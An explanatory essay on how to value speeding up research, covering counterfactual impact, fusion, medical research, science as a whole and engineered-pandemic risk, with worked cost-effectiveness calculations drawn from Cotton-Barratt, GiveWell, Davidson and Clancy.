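# How to value speeding up AI safety research relative to capability progress

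## What it means to value a speed-up

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two kinds. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and it includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a system) and testing. A government, company or donor can put spare money, staff or computing power into either. The choice depends partly on how much good comes from getting safety results sooner, and how much good or harm comes from getting more capable systems sooner. Similar questions come up for vaccines, fusion power and science as a whole.

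A speed-up is any change that makes a technology or result arrive earlier than it otherwise would, and its size is the amount of time gained. Valuing a speed-up means comparing the world where someone makes the change with the counterfactual world where nobody does.

### Later, not never

Most research results would probably be found eventually, whoever funded them. If one laboratory drops a problem, another can pick it up using the same earlier findings and instruments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on research priorities for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argues that if nobody does the work now, somebody will generally do it later. A solved problem also tends to keep yielding benefits whenever anyone uses the answer, so the value of the extra work is the benefits gained between the earlier date and the later one. He allows for exceptions. Someone who breaks a cypher to read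 a single message, and has no further use for the technique, benefits only once. The argument rests on reasoning rather than data, and it leaves open how often a given result would have come anyway, and how much later.

Correcting for what would have happened anyway can greatly reduce the estimated value of a discovery. Suppose a laboratory develops a vaccine that saves 100,000 lives a year, and the world uses it for thirty years. If a rival was three months behind with an equally good vaccine, the laboratory should be credited with saving 25,000 lives, which is 1/120 of the three million the vaccine saves over the thirty years.

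Let B be the benefit per year once the technology is in use, and Δt the time gained, in years. The speed-up is worth B × Δt. If an attempt to speed up the technology has a chance p of working, and gains nothing when it fails, its expected value is p × B × Δt. If the attempt costs C dollars, each expected unit of benefit costs C / (p × B × Δt) dollars.

Take an invented case. A vaccine will save 100,000 lives a year, and $50 million brings it forward by three months. That saves 100,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 lives, at $2,000 each. Now give the money only a 20 percent chance of working. The expected number of lives drops to 5,000 and the cost of each rises to $10,000. (The formula treats a 20 percent chance of three months exactly like a certain gain of about 18 days.)

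Real vaccines don't reach everyone on the first day, but this has little effect on the value of a speed-up. Suppose use builds up evenly over five years to the level that saves 100,000 lives a year. If the whole build-up starts three months earlier, then for nearly all of those five years the vaccine saves 5,000 more lives a year than it otherwise would, and the total is again 25,000. So B should be the benefit at full use. The calculation would fail if a factory or health service weren't ready any sooner, because the three months saved in the laboratory would then be spent waiting.

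### The comparison with bednets

A figure of $2,000 a life is hard to judge without comparing it to other uses of the money. One comparison is with a fixed-cost intervention, which buys a roughly known benefit per dollar whatever happens to other technologies. Cotton-Barratt's example is handing out insecticide-treated bednets against malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* (last updated September 2025) that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in 2022–2024 saved lives at an average of about $5,500 each.

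The hypothetical vaccine project and nets cost the same per life saved when $2,000 / p = $5,500, where p is the project's chance of success. The project therefore beats nets if p is above 0.36. If p is 0.2, it costs nearly twice as much per life as nets.

The $5,500 is an estimate that GiveWell reaches by averaging over past grants, weighting them by size and rounding up to the nearest $500 (GiveWell 2021). The next grant can look quite different. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is expected to avert 67,000 deaths (GiveWell, *Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). That is about $4,100 per death averted, and against that figure the vaccine project would need a 49 percent chance.

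Even the side of the comparison that is supposed to be known, the cost of averting a death, is quite uncertain. GiveWell's best guess is that this grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its standard benchmark, but its sensitivity analysis gives 5.4 times at the 25th percentile and 20.8 times at the 75th. If the cost of averting a death moved in proportion, it would lie between about $3,200 and $12,200, and the vaccine's break-even chance would be 63 percent at the lower cost and 16 percent at the higher.

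The value of a bednet grant also depends on what would have happened without it. The 2026 grant pays for up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell calculates that it will add only about 46 million to the number that reach people. The main reason is that the Global Fund, an international financing body, would otherwise have bought some nets itself, with money that will now go on delivery. GiveWell (2025) also described as speculative its estimate of how much a smaller 2023 grant for nets in the same country would speed up net campaigns. So bednet money partly buys a speed-up as well. It differs from money for vaccine research only in degree, but the difference matters because people have handed out nets many times before and measured the results.

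When the technology is far off, valuing a speed-up also involves discounting, which means counting later costs and benefits for less. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, distinguishes discounting money from discounting welfare, which are often conflated. He accepts that there are good reasons to discount money, since a dollar in hand can earn interest, but rejects counting a person's welfare for less merely because that person lives later. For health projects, Claxton, Asaria and Chansa (2019), in *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies*, recommend converting the different effects into a common equivalent, such as health or consumption, so that the discount rate doesn't have to account for several considerations at once.

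In the vaccine example, this can change the answer. Suppose the vaccine is twenty years away but the $50 million must be spent now. A patient donor could invest the money at 3 percent a year above inflation, have about $90 million after twenty years, and buy nets then. If nets still cost $5,500 per life saved, the vaccine project would need a 66 percent chance to match them, up from 36 percent. GiveWell expects its opportunities to become less cost-effective over time, which would lower the required chance.

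### Shift, rate and order

So far, a speed-up has meant moving a single date earlier. People also use "speeding up progress" to mean a lasting change in the rate of progress or a change in the order in which technologies arrive, and the calculation is different for each.

A shift is a one-off gain in time. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines a temporary burst of faster progress that leaves everything, from science to social norms, permanently one year ahead of where it would have been.

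A lasting increase in a field's rate of progress produces a growing lead. If a field works 10 percent faster permanently, a result due in ten years comes about eleven months early, and a result due in fifty years comes about four and a half years early. A temporary increase produces a shift, which is easy to confuse with a lasting change in rate. If the field works 10 percent faster for ten years and then returns to its normal pace, it stays one year ahead. Valuing a grant or tool that is said to make researchers 10 percent faster therefore requires knowing how long the effect lasts.

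Order involves at least two technologies. Suppose a method for making a dangerous pathogen is nine years away and the vaccine against it is ten years away. If both arrive a year earlier, the world is still exposed for twelve months, only sooner. If the vaccine alone arrives eighteen months earlier, it comes six months before the method, and there is no period of exposure. Ord calls this selective speed-up differential progress and treats it as a different intervention from advancing all progress together.

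The idea goes back at least to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that bans would work. In a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, he thought, nobody could probably stop a technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanomachines could end humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and potentially in what sequence. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors as early as possible, and delaying biological weapons as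 long as possible. He counted a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a country he considered responsible made it.

Applying this idea requires predicting which fields will reduce danger and which will add to it. *Differential technological development*, an early note by a research funder that took the term from Bostrom, raises the question of which areas of science look promising to speed up and which might create additional risks. The funder thought its ability to predict this was highly limited, and continued to presume by default that technological development is good.

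### Hazard, state risk and step risk

Bostrom's paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting, although he also thought it dangerous. He argued that humanity will have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other dangers in the meantime. Whether that argument works depends on how each risk builds up over time.

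A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. State risk accumulates with time spent in a dangerous situation. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk* notes that an asteroid is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk, sometimes called transition risk, comes from making a transition, however long that takes. The entry traces the distinction to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

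In a hypothetical example, a civilisation faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until it adopts a technology that ends the danger, and adopting the technology carries its own 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If the technology arrives in ten years, the chance of surviving both risks is 0.99^10 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. If it arrives in five, the chance is about 90 percent. The step risk of adopting the technology is 5 percent either way, so the whole gain comes from five fewer years of exposure to the annual risk.

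But suppose preparation can make the step safer. A year's delay adds about one percentage point of exposure, so it is worthwhile if the year's work cuts the step risk from 5 percent to below about 4. The EA Forum entry therefore sets no presumption for or against postponing a step, because the answer varies with the risk. The entry also associates state risk with natural dangers and step risk with man-made ones, but this fits only loosely. Nuclear war is man-made, yet it is a state risk, because the chance of one accumulates with every year that the arsenals stand ready.

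### Where the simple formula runs into trouble

The benefit per year, the delay and the chance of success were all known for the invented vaccine, but they are guesses for research of unknown difficulty. If a donor can't tell whether p is 2 percent or 40 percent, the cost per life could be anywhere from $5,000 to $100,000, a range that includes the cost for bednets. Uncertainty about benefits is the most common problem.

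The vaccine's gain stops at 25,000 lives because the world without the speed-up catches up after three months. It is much less obvious where to stop counting if the result is a permanently faster rate of discovery, the settlement of other planets, or the survival of the human species. The choice of stopping point can then affect the estimated value more than anything the money achieves.

Other benefits depend on finishing before something else happens. Suppose an epidemic will burn itself out in six months. Bringing a vaccine forward from month ten to month seven saves nobody, but bringing it forward another three months, to month four, saves everyone it reaches in time who would have died in the last two months of the epidemic. Safety research works the same way if it has to be ready before the AI systems it should protect against. Multiplying a yearly benefit by the time gained then gives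 the wrong answer. The value of a speed-up depends instead on the chance that the research would be too late without it and in time with it. Delaying the AI systems by three months helps as much in this respect as finishing the safety research three months sooner.

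## Fusion and medical research: speeding up a solution of unknown difficulty

Fusion reactors release energy by joining light atoms, and so far they are only experimental. Developing an economical one might take as much research again as the world has already done, or a hundred times as much, or it may never happen. So a donor can't look up the chance of success or how much sooner a grant would bring it. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives both from a rough guess at how hard the problem could be.

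### A guess spread over orders of magnitude

Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a difficulty, D, which is the total amount of resources needed to solve it. The problem is solved all at once when total resources reach D, with no partial solution before then. Since nobody knows D, he assumes it lies between a low figure x and a high figure y, and gives every tenfold range in between the same probability. If x is $1 billion and y is $10 trillion, there is a 25 percent chance that D lies between $1 billion and $10 billion, and the same chance that it lies between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

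The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

where log means the natural logarithm. In this example every doubling of z adds about 7.5 percentage points. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion costs $1 billion, while going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion costs a trillion for the same gain. Returns are logarithmic when they follow this pattern, with each doubling of total resources adding about the same expected benefit.

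Now suppose a field has spent z without success, which rules out every difficulty below z. Let p be the probability that a solution comes before total spending reaches y. The assumption spreads p evenly over a distance of log(y/z) on the logarithmic scale, and one more dollar covers a distance of 1/z. So one more dollar has a chance k/z of solving the problem, where

k = p / log(y/z).

Someone with no idea of the problem's scale might use a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, and would get a similar answer. The chance would be α/z, where α sets how likely extreme difficulty is. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can guess an upper limit more easily than α. Neither version suits a problem whose size people roughly know, so he suggests checking that no tenfold range holds more than about 30 percent of the probability.

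### One funder, this year or next

Cotton-Barratt starts with a funder who pays for all the research on a problem and has a dollar to spare. The funder can spend it on research now or in a year. The total research done by the end of next year is the same either way, so only two things differ. Spending now gives a k/z chance of having the solution a year early, which is worth kB/z if B is the benefit of having the solution for one year. Waiting earns i, the real interest rate, adjusted for any change in the cost of research.

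Research now is better as long as kB/z is larger than i. Since kB/z falls as spending accumulates, the best total to have spent so far is the one where they are equal:

z = kB / i.

If the interest rate is 3 percent and there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total research reaches a thousand times the amount done so far, the formula puts the best total spending at about 2.4 times the yearly benefit. If there is a two-thirds chance by the time it reaches a hundred times that amount, the best total is about 4.8 times the yearly benefit. Cotton-Barratt gives rounder figures of two and four. If the yearly benefit grows at the interest rate i, and spending grows smoothly with it, total spending is about one year's spending divided by i, so the best yearly spending is kB.

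The comparison assumes that a funder can postpone research at will. A funder can save money for later, but a trained physicist who can't find a job this year may not be available next year. The comparison also covers only one year ahead, which is enough if the case for extra research rises to a single peak and then declines.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had already been comparing causes informally by their scale (how large a problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it gets) and tractability (how easily more resources would solve it). In kB/z, B closely matches scale, 1/z matches neglectedness and k matches tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce these factors, and he takes the match as some evidence that they are sound. The formula also puts a number on tractability, which previously had none.

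That number doesn't vary much between problems, because the guess about difficulty affects it only through a logarithm. If y is a million times z instead of a hundred times, k falls by a factor of three. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* develops the point, defining tractability as the expected share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. If 10 percent is typical, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources for a 10 percent chance of being solved, and the essay argues that most problems people seriously consider are easier than that. So a donor who dismisses a cause 300 times larger than another because it is 100 times less tractable is making a strong claim.

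The argument doesn't cover impossible problems, such as perpetual motion, or problems that nobody yet knows how to attack, such as teleportation. It can also fail when a field has almost no money. One commenter on the essay looked into adapting to extreme heat, a neglected cause, and could not find any organisation to fund. Another pointed out that when COVID-19 emerged, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have given much chance of vaccinating billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

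### Fusion, with other funders in the field

Most donors join a field that others already pay for. Let R(n) be what the whole field spends in year n, so that R(0) is this year's spending. If the field was going to solve the problem in year n, a dollar given today lets it reach D one dollar sooner, which is 1/R(n) of a year. For example, in a field that spends $5 billion a year, $1 million gains an hour and three quarters. With p(n) as the chance that the solution comes in year n, the expected value of the dollar is the sum over all future years of

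p(n) × B / R(n).

Cotton-Barratt then assumes that spending grows at a constant rate f. Total spending grows at f too, so the even spread of difficulty gives every year the same chance of success, about f × p / log(y/z). Adding up 1/R(n) over the years gives about 1 / (f × R(0)). The growth rate cancels when these are multiplied, because faster growth brings the solution sooner but also makes today's dollar a smaller part of the effort. That leaves

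pB / (R(0) × log(y/z)).

His example is fusion, with R(0) at $5 billion a year, B at $1,000 billion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each extra dollar produces roughly $22 of benefit to society. He took this as a sign that the world may be spending far too little on fusion, and that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile.

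None of these inputs came from careful research. In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, the post inviting others to try the formula, he explains that he found a figure of $1.5 billion for yearly spending in a quick search and raised it to $5 billion to allow for non-financial inputs such as talent. The $1,000 billion was a guess, equal to a little over 1 percent of the world economy. The table applies the same formula, changing one input at a time.

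| Change to the fusion example | Benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| No change | $22 |
| The field spends $1.5 billion a year | $72 |
| The field spends $10 billion a year | $11 |
| A solution is worth $100 billion a year | $2 |
| Chance of success is 20 percent | $9 |
| Chance of success is 80 percent | $35 |
| Half chance comes within 10 times present resources | $43 |
| Half chance comes within 10,000 times present resources | $11 |

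The yearly benefit and present spending matter most, since an error in either changes the answer by the same factor. A thousandfold error in the upper limit changes the answer only fourfold.

Spending is the easier of the two to check. Cyprus Mail's *Global fusion energy investments hit record $4.48 billion* (2026) reports a survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, which found that 56 private companies had raised $4.48 billion in a year. Public projects add to that total. Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR* calls an analysis of private companies alone incomplete, because the European Union has put €6.8 billion into ITER, the international experimental reactor, through Fusion for Energy. Companies may not spend money in the year they raise it, but $5 billion now looks low for the whole field. If spending is $10 billion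 instead, the return is $11 per dollar.

The table doesn't show how much the answer depends on the chance of an early success. If the solution comes when total spending has grown tenfold, yearly spending has also grown tenfold, and a dollar given today moves the date by only a tenth as much. About half of the $22 therefore comes from the chance of success before total spending doubles, although that chance is only 7.5 percent. If fusion can't work before total spending doubles, and the same 50 percent is spread over the rest of the range, the return drops to about $12.50. If it can't work until total spending has grown tenfold, the return is about $4.

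To allow for this, Cotton-Barratt multiplies k by a factor, θ, that adjusts for how far the real odds depart from an even spread. He notes that θ can be close to zero for something like sending people to other stars. He also warns that the simple formula is suitable only if a solution within the next decade or two is plausible. If fusion spending grew by 3 percent a year, the first doubling alone would take 23 years.

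People who build reactors are more hopeful than that. In Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026), some 70 percent of fusion firms expect a first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. The firms have reasons to sound confident, and Cyprus Mail lists unsolved problems, including materials that can withstand constant bombardment by neutrons. But if their forecasts justified a half chance by the time total spending has quadrupled, the return would be about $54, still with $5 billion a year of spending. (This includes a small correction that the simple formula leaves out.)

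### Many problems at once

Medical research has thousands of problems, and few of its results are worth nearly as much as a working fusion reactor. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that such a field should also show logarithmic returns, this time in the progress people can observe afterwards as well as in their expectations.

Suppose the difficulties of a field's problems are spread over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to how useful the answers are. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains about as many problems, and about as much benefit, as the range before it, but takes ten times the resources to work through. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly the same pattern whether researchers choose the problems that offer the most benefit for the resources required, take the easiest first or work on everything in parallel.

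The pattern weakens when a field is close to running out of problems. In one of his spreadsheet examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Doubling total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units should halve the return on the next unit, but the return falls by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. The argument also assumes that no single discovery is far larger than the next largest. Where one is, he suggests returning to the single-problem model.

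For evidence of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt looks for fields where resources grew exponentially while results grew linearly. Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries. In the United States, new drugs were also approved at a roughly steady pace while spending on drug development grew exponentially. But drugs could have become more expensive to develop for other reasons too, and Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear how much of the increase comes from researchers having made the easy discoveries first.

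His other examples are less direct. The cost of manufactured goods tends to fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production, which fits logarithmic returns if firms learn in proportion to what they make and each improvement multiplies the effect of the others. Quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption, but that is weak evidence about research. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields. In new fields it followed a square root, so four times as many contributors brought twice as many first-rate ones, and returns diminished more slowly. These examples make logarithmic returns a reasonable first guess for an established field and a less reliable one for a new field.

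### Medical research against direct health work

Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) presents Cotton-Barratt's estimate for the whole field. The world was spending around $270 billion a year on medical research. He guessed that talent and other inputs brought the total to the equivalent of $600 billion a year, growing at 3 percent annually.

He measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. Life expectancy had been rising by two years a decade. He credited medical research with half a QALY per person per decade, or 0.05 a year, and guessed that three billion people benefit. He counted the gain only for the one person in 70 who dies in a given year, so each year's research produces about two million QALYs a year.

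That benefit shrinks over time, because later researchers would have made most of the same discoveries. Under logarithmic returns, the lead that a dollar of research provides shrinks as the field's total resources grow, here by 3 percent a year. The benefits add up to about 33 times the first year's amount, or around 70 million QALYs for $600 billion. That is about $8,500 per QALY, with a 90 percent range of $2,000 to $36,000.

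The estimate of half a QALY per decade was a guess, with a range from 0.15 to 1.5. Changing that estimate alone would put the cost anywhere from about $28,000 at the low end of the range to about $2,800 at the high end. If spending grew at 5 percent instead of 3, the lead would shrink faster and the cost would rise to about $14,000.

Britain's National Health Service typically pays for treatments that cost up to around $50,000 per QALY, so the estimate suggests that rich countries should spend more on medical research. But medical research as a whole was much less cost-effective than the best direct interventions, such as bednets and deworming. Max Dalton, a research intern who worked with Cotton-Barratt, used a figure of about 20 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) averted per $1,000 for the charities that Giving What We Can recommended.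 That is about $50 per DALY. If averting a DALY is worth about the same as gaining a QALY, average medical research cost about 170 times as much for the same benefit.

The value of research varies widely between diseases. Dalton applied the method to diseases of poor countries, which attract little commercial research, and got a median of 13.9 DALYs per $1,000, not far below the direct interventions. The estimate was 121 for diarrhoeal diseases and 0.058 for leprosy. Most of that gap comes from the number of people who suffer from each, since diarrhoeal diseases cause the loss of 89 million DALYs a year and leprosy 5,500.

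Dalton's 95 percent range for neglected diseases as a whole ran from 1.43 to 130, so the data could not show whether research or direct work was better. For salmonella, it ran from 1.3 to 4,179. The disease with the highest estimate also tends to be one whose errors happen to be favourable. He concluded that the figures justified more detailed study but not an immediate change in priorities.

One person's guesses at the same quantity can vary just as widely. In the discussion under *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, one person's inputs for research on ageing give a cost of about $110 per QALY, slightly worse than the best direct health work. The same person had earlier reached a figure a couple of orders of magnitude better for a conference talk, and put the difference down to having been in a more optimistic mood then.

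### If other funders react

The formula for fusion assumes that other funders don't change their plans. Cotton-Barratt thought this was approximately right, but that it could be wrong in either direction. A grant might attract other funders to the field in the medium term, or it might lead them to give less later because the best opportunities are gone.

The value of a donation depends heavily on how soon other funders react. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to fusion and another funder withdraws $100 million five years later in response, so the field is ahead for only those five years. If spending grows at 3 percent a year, the return per dollar falls from $22 to about $3. If instead each dollar immediately attracts another, each of the donor's dollars leads to $43 of benefit, although somebody has to provide the second dollar.

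Recent spending on fusion has changed sharply from year to year. According to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025), firms raised $2.64 billion in the year to July 2025, 178 percent more than the year before. The 2026 figure was 69 percent higher again. The head of the Fusion Industry Association attributes much of the growth to demand for electricity, including from data centres and AI. This shows that funders respond to the market, but we can't infer from it how they would respond to a grant.

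A solution also frees money that the field would otherwise have spent later. Cotton-Barratt counts this money separately and multiplies it by a factor V, because its owners may use it less well than the donor would. If V is 0.8, and interest and spending growth are both 3 percent, the freed money adds only about 9 cents to fusion's $22.

For neglected diseases, Dalton's median estimate was that each dollar would free 46 to 48 cents of research money, which he thought could double the benefit. Money no longer needed for treatment would add 5 to 17 DALYs per $1,000, depending on the disease. He calls this addition relatively small, but his median for neglected diseases as a whole was only 13.9.

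### If the solution comes in parts, or too late

Fusion will probably become useful gradually. If early results are valuable by themselves, some of the benefit comes sooner than the formula assumes. If a large routine job follows the discovery, the benefit comes later. For example, if building the first plants and training their operators will cost a known sum, the total needed can't be less than that sum, so the probability distribution should start above it. Cotton-Barratt also describes the case where a slow method is sure to work at a known cost. Research might then find a shortcut, but the total needed can't exceed the cost of the slow method.

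The formula also assumes that a year of fusion has the same present value whenever it comes. That holds if the benefit grows with the economy at a rate equal to the discount rate. If the benefit stays at $1,000 billion a year while the discount rate and spending growth are both 3 percent, the $22 falls to about $11. It would fall further if cheap solar power and batteries already met most of the demand when fusion arrived.

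This assumption fails when there is a deadline, as with the vaccine for an epidemic that ends on its own. In the fusion formula, moving the solution from year 30 to year 29 is worth as much as moving it from year 5 to year 4, but if the solution only has to arrive before year 10, neither change is worth anything. Cotton-Barratt modelled this kind of case for AI safety in 2015.

Under the same assumption about difficulty, an extra dollar raises the chance of finishing in time by about k/Z, where Z is the total the field will have spent by the deadline. If Z is $2 billion and k is the same as in the fusion example, about 0.11, an extra $1 million raises that chance by about 1 in 18,000. To value the grant, the donor multiplies this increase by the value of everything that depends on finishing in time, and the yearly benefit B no longer appears.

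## Science as a whole: a faster rate of progress, with dangerous inventions included

A donor who supports science as a whole can start from the average return on research, without guessing how hard any one problem is. Economists have estimated how much the world has spent on research and how fast productivity grew over the same period. Tom Davidson's *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022) calculates an average return for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving.

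### From a research dollar to higher incomes

Davidson begins with a deliberately crude example. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on research and development, and productivity in the leading economies grows by 1 percent a year. If spending rises by 1 percent, or $20 billion, for one year, growth that year should be 1.01 percent. Growth then returns to 1 percent, but everyone's income stays 0.01 percent higher than it would have been, which puts the world about three and a half days ahead.

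To add up such small gains, he assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. A 10 percent raise then does as much good for a rich person as for a poor one, and raising a thousand people's incomes by 0.01 percent does as much good as raising one person's by 10 percent. The example counts only the first fifty years, during which eight billion people are 0.01 percent richer. Together they gain as much as 400 million people whose incomes rise by 10 percent for one year.

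Cash does exactly as well in this example. A 10 percent raise for someone living on $500 a year costs $50, so $20 billion pays for 400 million such raises.

The full calculation counts benefits much further ahead, with a discount of only 0.2 percent a year for the chance that some disruption, such as extinction, prevents them. It also assumes that the population grows to 11 billion. Both changes raise the estimated value of research, but ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson uses an estimate, based on American data for 1930 to 2015, that each doubling of productivity makes the next idea about five times as hard to find. Extra research now leaves later researchers with fewer easy discoveries, so the lead of 0.01 percent shrinks over time, much as the lead did in the estimate for medical research.

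These changes mostly cancel out. Three others bring the result down to 45 percent of the crude example:

- He multiplies by 0.7 because people in poor countries may never get the full benefit of research done in rich ones. He calls this figure arbitrary.
- He multiplies by 0.4 because research isn't the only source of growth. He gives a quarter of the credit to people moving into work that suits them better, and a little over half of the rest to research, since European firms reported that it made up 55 percent of their innovation costs.
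- He multiplies by 1.5 because more productive workers also produce more machines, which raise incomes again.

An extra $20 billion of research is then worth a 10 percent raise for 180 million people, or about $110 of research per raise. Open Philanthropy measured its grants against the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On that scale, a dollar of average research scored 45, and a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year scored 100. Open Philanthropy's tentative bar for grants in global health and wellbeing was 1,000 in 2022, so average research reached 4.5 percent of it.

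A project could do much better than the average, but it would have to be about 22 times better to reach the bar. Davidson thought campaigns for more high-skilled visas might manage it, because they could add many researchers for little money. He also tried other assumptions about future growth. Most of them multiplied the result by between 0.4 and 7, and even a sevenfold increase would leave average research at about a third of the bar.

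The figure could rise much further if extra research now brought forward a technology that speeds up all later research, such as AI that can do research by itself, because incomes would then be higher for a very long time. (If the technology came on the same date anyway, research now would be worth less, because the faster research that followed would soon make up the difference.) Davidson gave no weight in the 45 to bringing such a technology forward, partly because the funder, where it took the technology seriously, preferred reducing its risks to hastening it. He also left out harms, such as those from experiments that make pathogens spread more easily, and thought that including them could reverse the conclusion.

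### One slightly better year in the United States

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), Matt Clancy, an economist at the same funder, put a dollar value on a change that sounds much smaller. He supposes that American income per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year. That is 5 percent more progress than usual, which puts the country about 18 days ahead.

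Income per person is around $90,000, so the gain is $90 per person. It recurs every year, because later growth starts from a higher base. The average American is about 40 and has 25 working years left. Across 340 million people, $90 a year for 25 years comes to $765 billion.

The health part assumes that medicine also makes 5 percent more progress. American life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years annually, so the extra gain is 0.005 years, or 1.8 days per person. Clancy values a year of life at $282,000, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Health and Human Services uses. The gain is then worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion for the country, which brings the total for both parts to about $1.2 trillion. At the top of the department's range, $1.5 million a year, the health part alone would exceed $2.5 trillion.

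Clancy acknowledges that his calculation leaves out discounting, population change and Americans not yet born, and that it holds the $90 constant although the gain should grow with the economy. He built a fuller model to address these simplifications, and it also gives $1.2 trillion at its default settings.

The $1.2 trillion benefit leaves out the cost of the extra research, but we can make a rough guess at it from Davidson's assumptions. American research spending, at 2.7 percent of national income, would be about $830 billion a year. If research accounts for 40 percent of growth, and an extra dollar achieves three-quarters as much as the average dollar, then 5 percent more growth takes about a sixth more research, or $140 billion. The return is about nine dollars for each extra dollar spent. It would be lower if the lead shrank over time, as it does in Davidson's model, and higher if we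 counted other countries' gains.

### Pausing science for a year

Faster science also brings dangerous discoveries sooner. In an interview quoted in Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Clancy gave the example of a cheap genetic engineering technology that anyone could use. If better ways of choosing research projects put science a year ahead, that technology would arrive early too.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compares that danger with the benefits by imagining a one-year pause in science. He supposes that small groups will at some point become able to make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. This begins a "time of perils", in which everyone faces an extra chance d of dying each year. The pause delays this period by a year, but it also makes the world lose a year of scientific progress.

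He first works through the choice for a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. A year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger, which kills the child with probability d. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected loss is 2dU, where U is the value of one lifetime. Science takes so long to reach most people that only the grandchild benefits. Higher income makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 percent better, and longer life makes it about 0.26 percent better. The year of science is worth having if 2d is less than the sum of these gains, so d must be below about 0.2 percent.

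His full models add up everyone's welfare. He estimates that research takes about 74 years to benefit the average person: 20 to become a usable technology and 54 to spread around the world. An engineered virus could spread in weeks. He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that something like transformative AI or a collapse of civilisation makes past trends useless as a guide. That leaves a 22 percent chance of getting through 74 years without such an event, so distant benefits count for much less than the earlier danger.

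Clancy based his estimate of the size of the danger, d, on a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists. Clancy derived d, which none of them forecast directly, from their answers about the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100, using his own assumptions about how many people such pandemics would kill. He got 0.0021 percent a year from the superforecasters and 0.0385 percent from the biosecurity experts, with the danger starting around 2037 or 2038.

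The table gives the value of a dollar of science on the same scale as Davidson's 45. In the simpler model, a year of science permanently raises population growth. In the second, the same number of people are born every year with or without the pause, and health gains gradually slow.

| Extra yearly chance of dying | Simpler model | Model with slowing health gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
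| 0.0021 percent (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385 percent (biosecurity experts) | 239 | 48 |
| Level at which science is worth nothing | 0.15 percent | 0.13 percent |

The choice of model changes the value of science by a factor of almost five but barely changes the break-even level of pandemic deaths. Clancy estimates that covid-19 raised the average person's chance of dying in 2021 by about 0.1 percent. The experts' figure is equivalent to another such year every two and a half years, and the superforecasters' figure to one every 48 years. In the simpler model, engineered pandemics would have to kill one and a half times as many people every year as covid did in 2021 to cancel the benefits of science.

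The date when the danger starts matters little. The experts' 239 falls to 227 if the danger begins next year unless science pauses, and rises to 305 if the danger has already begun and a pause can't delay it.

Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and Clancy says their forecasts are so noisy that they are only weak evidence that the danger will rise at all. But even if the true figure were three times the experts' estimate, science would still do more good than harm.

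### When the worst case is extinction

The calculation so far covers pandemics that kill people but don't end civilisation. Clancy also derived a yearly chance that an engineered pathogen causes extinction. The two groups are much further apart on this, at 1 in 625,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 for the experts. Once extinction is included, another year of danger puts at risk everything that would have come after the current era.

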